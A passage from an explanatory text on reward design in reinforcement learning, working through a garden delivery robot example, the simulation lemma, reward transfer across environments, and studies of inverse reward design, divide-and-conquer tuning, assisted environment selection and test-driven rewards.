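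To use this rule, the designer has to convert changes in the environment into points. The same choice can remain optimal under one kind of change but not another. With a lead of 2 points, the path stays optimal if it becomes one step longer, or if the failure probability on the gravel is 0.3. It does not stay optimal if the lawn is one cell narrower, because the short route then takes 3 steps, enters 1 grass cell and scores 14, which is better than the path.

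The lead is also a poor measure of stability when a small change in the environment can make the scores jump. With a time limit of 7 steps, the short route leads by 17 points, the largest lead in the table. With 8 steps, the robot can reach the door along the path, which then leads by 2. Closing a single gate can likewise stop the robot from arriving by what was the best route. The lead is a good measure of stability for quantities such as slipperiness, which change the scores gradually, but for time limits, walls and gates, a designer has to recalculate the scores.

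The designer also has to decide which options count as different. If the robot can follow either side of the path, the two versions have the same score, so the best policy's lead over the second-best is zero. Switching between them does no harm if nobody cares which side the robot uses. It is more useful to compare the best policy with the highest-scoring option that differs in a way that matters, such as crossing the lawn.

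### The simulation lemma

A standard result, the simulation lemma, limits how much the value of a policy can change when the environment changes. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on how a program should explore an unfamiliar environment. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose that in every state and under every policy, the average rewards in two environments differ by at most ε_R, and the probabilities of the next states differ by at most ε_T. The second difference is an L1 distance, which means that one adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities. For any policy, the values V and V̂ in the two environments then satisfy

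|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

The bound multiplies the error in the reward by 1/(1 − γ), the discounted number of steps, because the error can occur at every step. An L1 distance of ε_T means that a probability of ε_T/2 has moved from some next states to others. The best and worst states differ in value by at most 1/(1 − γ), so this shift changes the expected value by at most ε_T/(2(1 − γ)) at one step. It can recur at every step, and its effects begin one step later, which gives the remaining factor of γ/(1 − γ). Without discounting, the bound over H steps is ε_R·H + ε_T·H(H − 1)/4.

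Other papers use different constants. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) multiplies the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance, by 2γ/(1 − γ)². When both bounds use the same distance, its constant is twice Lobel and Parr's. Both bounds are correct, but the larger is looser than necessary. However, *Reward-Free Curricula* averages the distance over the states and actions that the policy visits in one of the environments, so a new wall in a corner that the robot never enters adds nothing to the bound. In Lobel and Parr's version, a single wall anywhere on the map can make ε_T as large as possible.

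Rewards for the delivery robot range from −4 to 19 per step, so the second term must be multiplied by 23. Suppose γ = 0.9 and gravel makes three steps of the path fail half the time, but not the last step. The robot loses 1 point for each attempt whether or not it moves, so ε_R is 0. Half the probability moves from the next cell to the present one, so ε_T is 1. The bound is 23 × 45 = 1,035 points, while the path's actual value falls by about 3.5, from 3.87 to 0.42. No two discounted values in this problem can differ by more than 230, so the bound gives no information here.

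Lobel and Parr explain that the usual derivation overestimates how errors accumulate. It allows a further ε_T of error at every step, even after the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. At least a fraction (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ of the overlap remains after t steps, which gives

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

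No smaller general bound is possible, because the values differ by exactly this amount in one pair of two-state environments. In the first environment, the robot stays in a rewarding state forever. In the second, it slips into a worthless state with probability ε_T/2 at each step, which has the same effect as lowering the discount factor.

In the gravel example, the new bound is 188 points, down from 1,035 but still far above 3.5. The rest of the gap arises because the lemma covers every policy and assumes the worst possible change in every state, while the gravel affects three cells and only delays the robot.

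*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr as showing that the dependence on the errors and the time horizon in such bounds is tight. For the original bound, this holds only when the errors are close to zero. Lobel and Parr's main point is that the bound is loose for larger errors.

### Why the lemma gives little information about the choice of action

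The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the simulation lemma as a comparison of a single policy under two Markov decision processes, but predicting behaviour requires comparing different policies in the new process. The lemma also limits the size of the change in value but not its direction. Adding two steps to both routes changes both values by 2 without affecting the choice, whereas near p = 0.4 a change of less than 0.2 in the path's value was enough to make the robot switch routes. The new gate changes the best behaviour even though the values of both old routes stay the same.

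Together, the lemma and the lead can guarantee that a choice stays the same, but the guarantee is very weak. At γ = 0.9 the short route leads by 2.14, so it stays ahead if no value changes by more than 1.07. If we allow for slipping in any cell, the lemma guarantees this only for failure probabilities below about 0.05%. If only the lawn becomes slippery, the short route actually remains better than the path until the failure probability reaches about 37%.

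The lemma is more useful for limiting regret. Lobel and Parr note that if a robot learns the optimal policy for an approximate model and uses it in the real environment, it loses at most twice the bound. If the model and the real environment are similar enough, the learned policy will do nearly as well as the real optimum, even when the two policies produce different routes. This may be enough for a designer who cares only about total reward, but one who has to tell the gardener whether the robot will cross the lawn needs to calculate both routes.

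### Other drivers and the robot's own body

The robot's map can stay the same while the people around it behave differently. Other drivers are part of a self-driving car's environment, and their reactions are part of its transition probabilities. Suppose the car has to merge into another lane, with a weight of −1 on each second and −20 on each time it brakes hard. It can merge at once, which takes 5 seconds but forces it to brake hard if the other driver doesn't make room. Or it can wait for a large gap, which takes 12 seconds.

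If other drivers make room with probability q, merging at once scores −5 − 20(1 − q) and waiting scores −12, so merging at once is better when q is above 0.65. In a town where 80% of drivers make room, merging at once scores −9, so the car merges. In a city where half of them do, it scores −15, so the car waits. These numbers are invented, but they show how a car can look confident in one place and timid in another with the same weights.

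Other drivers can also react to the car's policy, which makes the transition probabilities depend on the car's past behaviour. If drivers learn that the car brakes whenever they hold their position, fewer of them may make room, so q may fall. Once q is below 0.65, waiting becomes the better choice, and a designer who measured q before the car was on the road would predict its best behaviour incorrectly.

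Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) give a similar motivation for *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. People demonstrate good driving on a closed test track, but the car then has to drive on city streets. Hao and colleagues assume the reward is the same in both places, while the transition probabilities, discount factor and amount of softening may differ. Their experiment used a simulator of sepsis treatment, so it does not show how well a reward transfers from one road to another.

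A robot's body counts as part of its environment, so changes to the body can also change the optimal behaviour. Under the humanoid reward of Wang and colleagues, if a heavy load raises the torque in a joint from 100 to 120 newton-metres, the penalty on squared torque rises from 2 to 2.88. The extra 0.88 per step is close to the 1.0 that the robot can earn for matching its commanded forward speed. A gait that needs less torque in that joint but matches the commanded speed less closely might then become optimal. Worn joints or a weak motor can also change the best gait.

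### Telling adaptation from failure

When a robot crosses a lawn it used to avoid, its designer can't tell from that change alone whether anything has gone wrong. She has to check whether the new behaviour is optimal under her true reward in the new environment, meaning that its regret there is zero.

Suppose the path has become 12 steps long, and the robot's grass weight may or may not match the designer's true one.

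| Robot's grass weight | True grass weight | Route on the new map | Has the route changed? | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | Short route | Yes | 0 |
| −3 | −5 | Short route | Yes | 2 |
| −5 | −5 | Path | No | 0 |
| −5 | −3 | Path | No | 2 |

In all four cases the robot took the 8-step path on the original map, with no regret. On the new map, a robot with a weight of −3 crosses the lawn, which is a sensible adaptation if the designer's true weight is also −3 and a failure if it is −5. A robot with a weight of −5 keeps to the path. This unchanged behaviour is also a failure if the true weight is −3, even though it looks reliable, because the robot wastes eight steps to avoid two grass cells that the designer would have accepted.

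The designer can judge the new route without knowing her exact true weight, by deciding whether she would accept eight extra steps to keep the robot off two cells of grass. If she would, her true penalty is more than 4 points per cell, and the robot is wrong to cross. She has to take the extra steps into account, because if she remembers only that the robot "should stay off the grass", she may object to behaviour that follows from her own priorities.

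A robot with the correct weights can still behave badly. If its map is outdated, it may believe that the path is still blocked and cross the lawn, with a regret of 2. A poor planner may overlook the path altogether. Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward by training a policy on it and measuring the policy's performance under the true reward. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) criticises this method because a bad result may come from the reward or from the search for a policy. In a small environment, a designer can separate the two by computing the optimal policy for the robot's weights on the correct map. If the robot's behaviour scores lower than this policy under the same weights, the fault is in its map or its planner. If the robot follows the policy and the designer still objects, the fault is in the weights or the features.

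In larger environments, where exact planning is impractical, researchers can compare two reward functions directly. One method, EPIC, adjusts for differences that don't affect the optimal policy and then measures how closely the rewards agree. It evaluates them on transitions between all pairs of states, including impossible ones, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Learned rewards are likely to be arbitrary on impossible transitions. A later method by Wulfe and colleagues uses a model of the environment to choose transitions that are at least close to possible. They report that in simulations of navigation and of a robot arm, their measure predicts policy performance much better than EPIC does when the rewards are learned.

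This improvement depends on the environment staying roughly the same after training. EPIC uses impossible transitions, which in theory makes it robust to arbitrary changes in the dynamics, because a transition that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. A designer who expects such changes can't rely on a comparison that leaves those transitions out. For example, two rewards could agree on every transition in a garden without a pond but disagree completely about driving into a pond. The designer may never have considered such terrain, which is a problem for testing as well as for comparing rewards.

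### One reward in many environments

Villin and colleagues tested how well a single linear reward works when the dynamics vary. They generated small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, keeping the expert's true reward the same but varying the transition probabilities. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, then tested it on 1,000 new ones. Some methods learned a reward and computed a new policy for each environment, while others learned one policy and used it everywhere. The table gives each method's largest loss of true reward in any of the new environments, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set. In the "uniform" sets, all the environments differed strongly from one another, and in the "mixed" sets, some pairs were much more alike than others.

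| What the method learned | Uniform | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, from environments that the program selected | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward, from all ten environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| One policy, trained to be robust across environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| One policy, copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

A reward learned from several environments and optimised again in each new one did better than either kind of fixed policy. Its advantage over the copied policy was large for the uniform sets, but small for the mixed sets unless the program chose its own training environments. When the training environments all provided the same information about the reward, the methods performed similarly on them, and imitation was good enough.

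Villin and colleagues also used 49-cell mazes with the same start and the same three rewarded goals, but with walls in different places. These are layout changes, like the delivery robot's longer path. In some mazes the walls blocked every goal, so the relative values of the goals had no influence on the optimal behaviour.

The conditions favoured reward learning because the environments were small enough for exact planning, the researchers knew the true reward was linear, and the expert followed it in every environment. In practice, people may change their priorities in a new place, and a robot's planner is usually approximate. The features were separate indicators for individual states and actions, so the experiments do not test how well a few meaningful features, such as grass cells and steps, carry over to a new map.

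With both kinds of training set, the reward learned from one environment did worse than the policy copied from one environment. Computing a new policy for each environment helps only if the reward is accurate enough about the trade-offs that arise there. Someone who watches the delivery robot take the 8-step path learns only that a grass cell is at least as bad as two steps. Penalties of 2.5 and 10 both fit that observation, but on the map with the 12-step path, the robot crosses the lawn if the penalty is 2.5 and stays on the path if it is 10.

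## Setting the weights by hand and testing them in new environments

Many different weights can produce the same route. But a designer usually knows how the robot should behave in several environments, and the desired behaviour in each one rules out some weights.

### Bounds from familiar environments

The delivery robot's designer has to choose g, the number of points the robot loses for each grass cell. In her own garden, the robot loses 4 + 2g points if it crosses the lawn and 8 if it takes the 8-step path. She is sure it should take the path, so g must be at least 2. Her neighbour has the same lawn but a 12-step path, and the designer would let the robot cross there, so g can be at most 4.

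To narrow the range, she can imagine a garden with a 10-step path, where the two routes tie at g = 3. If she would want the robot to take the path there, g is between 3 and 4, and if she would want it to cross the lawn, g is between 2 and 3. She can narrow the range further with a wider lawn. When crossing means entering 10 grass cells, one more step on the path changes the value of g at which the routes tie by only 0.1.

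The same reasoning works for any number of features. In each environment, the weights that produce the behaviour she wants form a cone, and she needs weights that lie in all of these cones. A linear programme can find such weights or show that none exist. She should require a lead of, say, half a point rather than zero, because otherwise setting all the weights to zero would meet every requirement.

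### When no weights fit

Suppose a third garden has the same lawn and a 7-step path, and the designer wants the robot to cross the lawn there. Then g must be at most 1.5, which contradicts the lower bound of 2. She accepts four extra steps to spare two grass cells in one garden but refuses three extra steps in the third. If she means both judgements, the gardens must differ in some way that matters to her but that her features don't measure.

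Perhaps the 7-step path runs past a bedroom window. If passing the window loses h points, the path loses 7 + h points. With g = 3 and any h above 3, the robot crosses the lawn, and the weights fit all three judgements.

However, she can't tell from the conflict which feature is missing. Her own lawn might be newly sown, so that its grass deserves a higher penalty than ordinary grass. To decide between these explanations, she can imagine a garden with an ordinary lawn, an 8-step path and no window. She should want the robot on the path if the window was the reason, and on the lawn if the new grass was.

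The conflict could also have other causes. She may have misjudged one of the gardens, or its map may be wrong. She may also want a compromise that no weights would produce, such as the middle route. Finding no conflict doesn't prove that the features are complete, especially after only two or three gardens.

### How experts tune rewards

Most designers adjust the reward by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 reinforcement learning experts how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92% reported using trial and error. They also cite a survey by Knox and colleagues of research on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, in which every publication reported using trial and error. According to Booth and colleagues, the survey also found that informally adding rewards to speed up learning is likely to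 change which behaviour is optimal.

In one study of how well setting the weights by hand works, 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning had an hour to write a reward for a small simulated world. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal is to be free of hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The designer chooses four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, so the reward is linear in four indicator features.

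The researchers computed the best behaviour for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the real task as the best possible behaviour. 83% of the rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners.

One participant set the reward at −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. These rewards work when the food and water are in adjacent corners. When they are in opposite corners, the agent does best by standing at the water and staying hungry, which earns 0.5 on most steps. In the smaller of the study's two grids, the food is between 3 and 9 steps from the water. The chance of walking 3 steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9³, or 73%, but for 9 steps it is 39%. On the longer walk, the agent usually becomes thirsty before it can eat, and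 loses the 0.5 per step it would have earned by staying at the water.

Booth and colleagues concluded from what participants said as they worked that people made such mistakes mainly because they rated how good each condition seemed by itself. 83% of participants did this, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants wrote something more elaborate.

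Trial and error can also fit the weights to the learning program. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well an agent did on the real task after training on them. The rankings under two different learning rates had a correlation of only 0.11 (1 would mean identical rankings), even though the learning rate is a setting of the program and has nothing to do with what the designer wants. A designer who adjusts weights until the robot behaves well is therefore partly adjusting them to suit the program, and may have to start again when she replaces it.

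The study covers one toy problem. Most participants were students working for an hour, so a professional team would probably make fewer mistakes, although it would also have more than four numbers to choose.

### A separate reward for each environment

Tuning is frustrating partly because a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment can spoil it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, and a program then combines them.

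The program assumes only that each reward leads to good behaviour in its own environment, and does not average the designer's weights. Suppose the delivery robot's designer writes g = 5 for her own garden and g = 1 for her neighbour's. Any g above 2 keeps the robot on the 8-step path in her garden, and any g below 4 sends it across the neighbour's lawn, so values between 2 and 4 produce the right behaviour in both. If every g from 0 to 10 was equally likely beforehand and the designer makes no mistakes, every value from 2 to 4 is now equally likely, with a mean of 3. The program uses Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each possible true reward from evidence, and allows for some mistakes by the designer. The robot then plans with the mean weights under these probabilities.

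Ratner and colleagues compared this with ordinary tuning in two studies. In one, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set weights for a robot on a grid, in five environments. In the other, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move near a person, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods. The researchers had chosen a true reward and showed participants the route or movement it produced, but not its weights. In the grid study, the researchers measured regret in 100 new environments.

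On average over the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51% less time and led to 70% less regret. People also found it easier, and on the grid the average rating for speed and ease of use rose from 2.35 to 5.49. Part of the improvement could have come from the Bayesian inference instead of the separate rewards, so the researchers also applied inference to the jointly tuned reward. This reduced its regret, but separate rewards still did significantly better.

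In further experiments on the grid, the advantage of separate rewards depended on how many of the five terrain types each environment contained. Separate rewards did better than joint tuning when each environment contained three or four types, and about the same when each contained two or all five. With two types, there is only one trade-off to set, so both methods are easy. With all five, the designer has to balance every type in every environment, so treating the environments separately doesn't simplify the task.

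Designing separate rewards saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. Regret was lower and ratings were higher for every number of environments. The reduction in regret was not significant when only a small range of weights produced the right route in each environment. Such environments are hard to tune even one at a time, but they put tight bounds on the weights, and both methods had less regret after using them.

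Participants could see the behaviour they were meant to produce, so these studies measured how well people can find weights for a known goal. A real designer also has to decide what she wants in each environment, and she may be wrong.

### Errors that tests do not expose

Both ways of tuning depend on the environments the designer looks at. Suppose a gardener plants a flower bed, and the robot can reach the door in 3 steps by driving through it. The reward function has no feature for flowers, so this route scores 20 − 3 = 17, and the robot chooses it over the path, which scores 12. If the designer's true weight for driving through a flower bed is −50, the route is worth 17 − 50 = −33 to her, and the regret is 12 − (−33) = 45.

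As with Alice's lava, no number of tests in gardens without flower beds could have exposed this error. Even a test in a garden with a flower bed may not expose it. If the way through the flowers takes 9 steps, the 8-step path is better under both her weights and the robot's.

A correction can also pass a test while leaving most of the error in place. Suppose she sees the robot among the flowers, adds the missing feature with a weight of −6, and tests again. The flower route now scores 11, so the robot returns to the path. But when a new fence lengthens the path to 12 steps, the path scores 8, the lawn 10 and the flower route 11, and the robot drives through the flowers again. Her test showed only that the penalty was above 5. If she had asked herself how many extra steps she would accept to save the flower bed, she would have noticed that a penalty of 6 was far too small.

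A poor planner can also hide an error in the reward. If the robot's search misses the gap in the hedge that leads to the flowers, the faulty reward does no damage until someone improves the search. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove an abstract result of this kind, in which random or simple behaviour is safe but a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, misspecified objective tends to cause a catastrophe.

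### Why the same error is harmless in one place and costly in another

Let e be the robot's weights minus the designer's. When the robot compares two routes a and b, the error changes the difference in score by

e · (μ_a − μ_b)

so an error matters only if it affects features in which the available routes differ. Without a flower bed, no two routes differ in their flower totals, and an error of 50 in that weight changes no comparison. With the flower bed, the new route minus the path is (−5, 0, 0, 1), in the order steps, grass, arrival, flowers. The robot's weights value this difference at 5 points and the designer's at −45.

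Karwowski and colleagues turn this idea into a measure. They treat a reward as a vector with one coordinate for each state-action pair, and project it onto the directions in which the achievable occupancies can differ. This removes the part of the reward that cannot affect any comparison between policies. They then measure the angle between two projected rewards, which is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies in the same order. The projection depends on the transition probabilities, so the angle between the same two rewards can differ between environments.

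A similar calculation works with feature weights. Suppose the lawn and the 8-step path are the only routes, and the designer's true weights are (−1, −3, 20).

| Robot's grass weight | Angle between the weights | Angle after projection | Robot's route | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | 76° | 0° | Path | 0 |
| −1.9 | 3° | 180° | Lawn | 2 |

With only two routes, the achievable set is a line segment, so the projected weights can only point the same way or in opposite directions. The grass weight of −200 is harmless here, although it is far from the true weight. The weight of −1.9 is close to the true weight but on the wrong side of the switching point, so it produces the wrong route. In the neighbour's garden, where the path takes 12 steps, the robot with the weight of −200 wrongly keeps to the path, and the one with −1.9 correctly crosses the lawn.

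The angle measures disagreement about the order of the policies, not how much the policies differ in value. In the table, the regret is only 2 at an angle of 180° because the two routes are worth nearly the same to the designer.

Karwowski and colleagues made faulty rewards by mixing the true reward with a random one in increasing proportions. In an example with two states and two actions, small amounts of the random reward did no harm. Once the angle between the faulty and true rewards passed a threshold, training on the faulty reward ended at a different corner of the set of achievable occupancies, and the true reward fell towards the end of training.

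### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer cannot list every terrain in advance, but the robot can allow for this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the example of Alice and the lava to introduce inverse reward design, a method in which the robot treats the reward it receives as evidence about the true reward. The robot needs to know the training environment, which is the environment the designer had in mind when she wrote the reward.

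The method starts with a model of the designer. Let v be the weights she writes, w her true weights, and μ(v) the feature expectation of the behaviour that v produces in the training environment. The model assumes that she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there:

P(v | w) ∝ exp(β w · μ(v))

The number β expresses how good the designer is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she picks weights at random, and when β is large she almost always picks weights that lead to the best behaviour. In the paper, she expects the robot to follow the softened choice rule instead of always taking the best route.

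The robot then reverses the model to find out which true weights are likely, given the weights it received:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · μ(v)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · μ(u)) over all the weights u that the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) prevents a candidate w from seeming likely just because it gives a high score to every behaviour.

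Suppose the training garden contains only the lawn and the 8-step path, and the designer's reward sends the robot along the path. The robot starts with two equally likely grass penalties, 1 and 3. For simplicity, assume that β is 1, that the robot always takes the best route, and that half of the rewards the designer might have written lead to each route. If her true penalty is 3, the path is worth 12 and the lawn 10, so under the model she has an 88% chance of writing a reward that leads to the path. If it is 1, the path is still worth 12 but the lawn is worth 14, so the chance is 12%. After seeing her reward, the robot therefore assigns a probability of 88% to a penalty of 3.

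The robot learns nothing about flowers. The values of the path and the lawn don't depend on whether the true flower weight is −50, 0 or +50, so these three possibilities keep their original probabilities. This is true even if the designer explicitly set the flower weight to 0, because that number had no effect in the garden she was thinking of.

Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written, so the paper offers two approximations. One uses a random sample of rewards. The other treats the designer's reward as if it were β demonstrations of the behaviour μ(v) and applies a standard method for learning from demonstrations.

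### Planning for the worst case

The robot must now choose a route using a range of possible weights. If it maximises the average score, the spread of the weights doesn't affect its choice, because for a linear reward this is the same as planning with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample several sets of likely weights, find each route's lowest score across them, and choose the route where that score is highest.

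| Route in the garden with flowers | Flower weight −50 | Flower weight 0 | Flower weight +50 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the flower bed | −33 | 17 | 67 | 17 | −33 |
| Path | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A robot that maximises the average drives through the flowers, and one that plans for the worst case takes the path.

The robot can plan for one worst-case set of weights over the whole route or for a separate worst case at each step. The stepwise method is more cautious because the assumed weights can change from one step to the next. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found it substantially more reliable in preliminary tests. They suspect this is because the robot has only a limited sample of weights. With a single worst case for the whole route, one set in that sample would have to penalise every unfamiliar terrain at once.

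### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid with dirt, grass, a target and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava.

One experiment looked at side effects, much like the flower bed example. The robot had a feature for lava, but lava never appeared in training. A robot that took the reward literally might drive through lava, while the robot using inverse reward design had no information about the lava weight and so avoided the lava.

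In another experiment, the robot had two sensors that each identified the terrain and always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The delivery robot would have the same problem if it recognised the door by both its colour and its doormat. In a garden where the two always appear together, the 20 points could belong to the colour, the mat or any mixture of them. If a new garden has a shed with a door of the right colour but no mat, the shed could be worth anywhere from 0 to 20 points. The house door is worth 20 however the points are divided, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes there unless the trip is very long. In Lavaland, the robot that planned for the worst case also preferred the target on which both sensors agreed.

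In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each cell. The researchers fitted the designer's reward, a linear function, to 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains. The cautious robot still entered lava less often than the literal one. Both robots did worse when the reward instead used the output of a program that classified every cell as dirt, grass or target, because such a program may label lava as the target.

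The researchers measured only how often the robot entered lava. A robot that never moved would have had a perfect result, so the experiments do not show how much useful work the robot gives up by being cautious. The designer was also simulated, and in the first two experiments the written reward was random, so the tests provide little evidence about the mistakes people make.

### Weaknesses of worst-case planning

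A harmless-looking change to a feature can alter the cautious robot's behaviour. Suppose the grass penalty could be either 1 or 3. The designer can count the grass cells the robot enters and penalise each one, or count how many of the lawn's two cells it avoids and reward each one.

| Feature | Route | Score if g = 1 | Score if g = 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells entered | Short route | 14 | 10 | 10 |
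| Cells entered | Path | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Cells avoided | Short route | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Cells avoided | Path | 14 | 18 | 14 |

For either value of g, changing the feature adds the same amount to both routes, so an ordinary planner would not be affected. But a planner that goes by the worst case chooses the path with one feature and the lawn with the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, and that a robot needs something to compare its scores with. They tried three reference points: the starting state, the behaviour from the training environment, and a kind of average over all trajectories. In Lavaland the training behaviour worked best. With that reference point, the delivery robot scores every route relative to the path and takes the path with either feature. The researchers attribute the Lavaland result to the similarity between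 their training and test maps, and expect the best reference point to vary with the situation.

Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good things it has not seen before. If driving through the new terrain was really worth +50, the robot gave up 55 points by taking the path. The paper gives the example of a giant pot of gold and predicts that the robot will eventually have to ask the designer about such cases.

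Finally, the true reward must be close to one of the rewards that the robot considers, all of which were linear in these experiments. If the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, a weighted sum of the three probably could not express that grass is mildly bad, dirt is good and lava is terrible, and being cautious about the weights would not fix this.

### Asking about second-best behaviour

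Inverse reward design learns only which behaviour is best in the training environment. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) learn more from the same environment by asking the designer to choose between reward functions that may both be wrong. In their example, a program buys flights for someone who dislikes overnight flights. Her favourite flight is direct and in the daytime, so the program can't tell from it how much she minds flying at night. It therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that selects a cheap overnight flight and one that selects a more expensive daytime flight.

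The delivery robot's designer could do the same without visiting another garden. Suppose the robot can also make an 11-step detour around the back of the house. The path is the best of the three routes, but from this the robot can infer only that g is above 2. If the designer also says she prefers the detour to the lawn, the robot can infer that g is above 3.5.

The program picks the question whose answer should be most informative. It can offer the designer a small set of complete reward functions to choose from, or fix most of the weights and let the designer adjust one or two. In simulations with 20 features, as few as five choices from small sets led to less regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. A single question with many options gave more information at the start but could not reveal preferences between inferior behaviours.

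These results come from simulated designers who made a known kind of random error. Real people may find it hard to compare two bad behaviours that differ in many ways. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has the same limitation as its predecessor. If the training environment contains no flower beds, no question about behaviour there can reveal the weight on flower beds.

### Choosing the test environments

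A designer with a simulator can generate far more environments than she can look at. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), a program chooses which one to show her next. She revises the reward so that it works in that environment. The program then updates its probabilities for the true weights, using the same model of the designer, and the cycle repeats.

The program selects the environment with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. If every g from 2 to 4 is equally likely, a garden with an 8-step or a 12-step path gives no information, because all of these penalties lead to the same route in each garden. A 9-step path has its switching point at 2.5, so there is a 25% chance that the designer will want the lawn, and her answer gives 0.81 bits of information on average. A 10-step path divides the range in half and gives a full bit. The best test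 is therefore one where different plausible weights produce different behaviour, and the current reward also has a good chance of being wrong there.

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward had six features, including speed, control effort and closeness to other vehicles. They compared their method for choosing environments with random choice and with a rule that picked the most crowded roads. With simulated designers, their method led to significantly less regret in new environments than either alternative. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, including one where the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

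They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each method. This time they had no known true reward, so they counted seven kinds of failure, such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The rewards from their method caused the fewest failures on average. The experts also gave poor ratings to some behaviour that involved none of these failures, including several near misses, which a designer checking only for the seven failures would not have found.

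The program has to solve a planning problem for each sampled set of weights in each candidate environment, which is practical only with a fast simulator. The other cars drove at constant speed, so the tests did not include drivers who react to the robot. The program can only propose environments from the collection it has, so it can propose one with a flower bed only if someone has already put flower beds into the simulator. He and Dragan warn that if this collection differs greatly from the places where the robot will work, unexpected failures remain possible.

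### Pass-fail tests instead of weights

The seven rules in that study served to judge the rewards, but a designer can also make such rules the robot's objective. In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026), the designer writes tests of whole trajectories. A pass-fail test sets a requirement, such as "the torso stays above a certain height", and an indicative test gives a number that helps the robot improve, such as the height itself. The robot aims to pass all the pass-fail tests, and any two trajectories that do so count as equally good.

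The robot still needs a reward to learn from, so the program constructs one by comparing pairs of the robot's trajectories. The trajectory that passes more tests is better. If both pass the same number, the program checks the tests in turn, starting with the one that earlier trajectories have passed least often, and picks the trajectory that passes the first test on which the two differ. If both pass the same tests, the program compares the indicative numbers, starting with the one that has improved least. One neural network learns to score trajectories in agreement with these comparisons, and another divides each score into rewards for single steps.

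Yu and colleagues describe two earlier uses of tests. Jaensch and colleagues (2022) revised a reward until the robot passed a list of test cases, and Fischer and colleagues (2024) inferred the weights of a cost function from driving scenarios instead of demonstrations.

In simulated control tasks, the new method did as well as or better than the tasks' standard hand-written rewards when both used the same learning algorithm. In one task, where a two-legged robot must run, the standard reward gives standing height three times the weight of an upright torso. The robot trained on that reward kept its torso upright but did not stand tall enough. The robot trained on tests met both requirements and ran about as fast, but its height, posture and speed varied more during a run. With a different learning algorithm, the method did clearly worse than the standard rewards on some tasks.

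With tests, the designer chooses thresholds instead of weights, and thresholds can be harder to carry over to a new environment. Suppose the delivery robot must arrive within 10 steps and enter no grass. In the designer's garden, the path passes both tests. In her neighbour's garden, the path takes 12 steps and fails the time limit, while the short route fails the grass test. Each route passes one test, so the program would choose the route that passes the test with the lower success rate so far. That rate depends on the robot's training history, not on how much the designer minds grass. A grass weight of −3 is enough to choose between the routes in both gardens, provided that it is the right weight.

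She can avoid this by using tests to check the weights, not to replace them. She writes down what the robot must do in each garden she knows, and reruns all these tests whenever she changes a weight, a feature or the planner. The tests would have caught a correction that worked in one garden and spoiled another, but not the missing flower weight.

The evidence for all these methods comes from simulations of Ratner and colleagues' arm, He and Dragan's cars and Yu and colleagues' running figure. The planners had accurate models or could practise as often as necessary. When a test fails on a physical robot, the designer must also find out whether the weights, the sensors or the motors were at fault, and none of these experiments measured how much harder that makes her work.

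## Inferring the weights from behaviour in one or several environments

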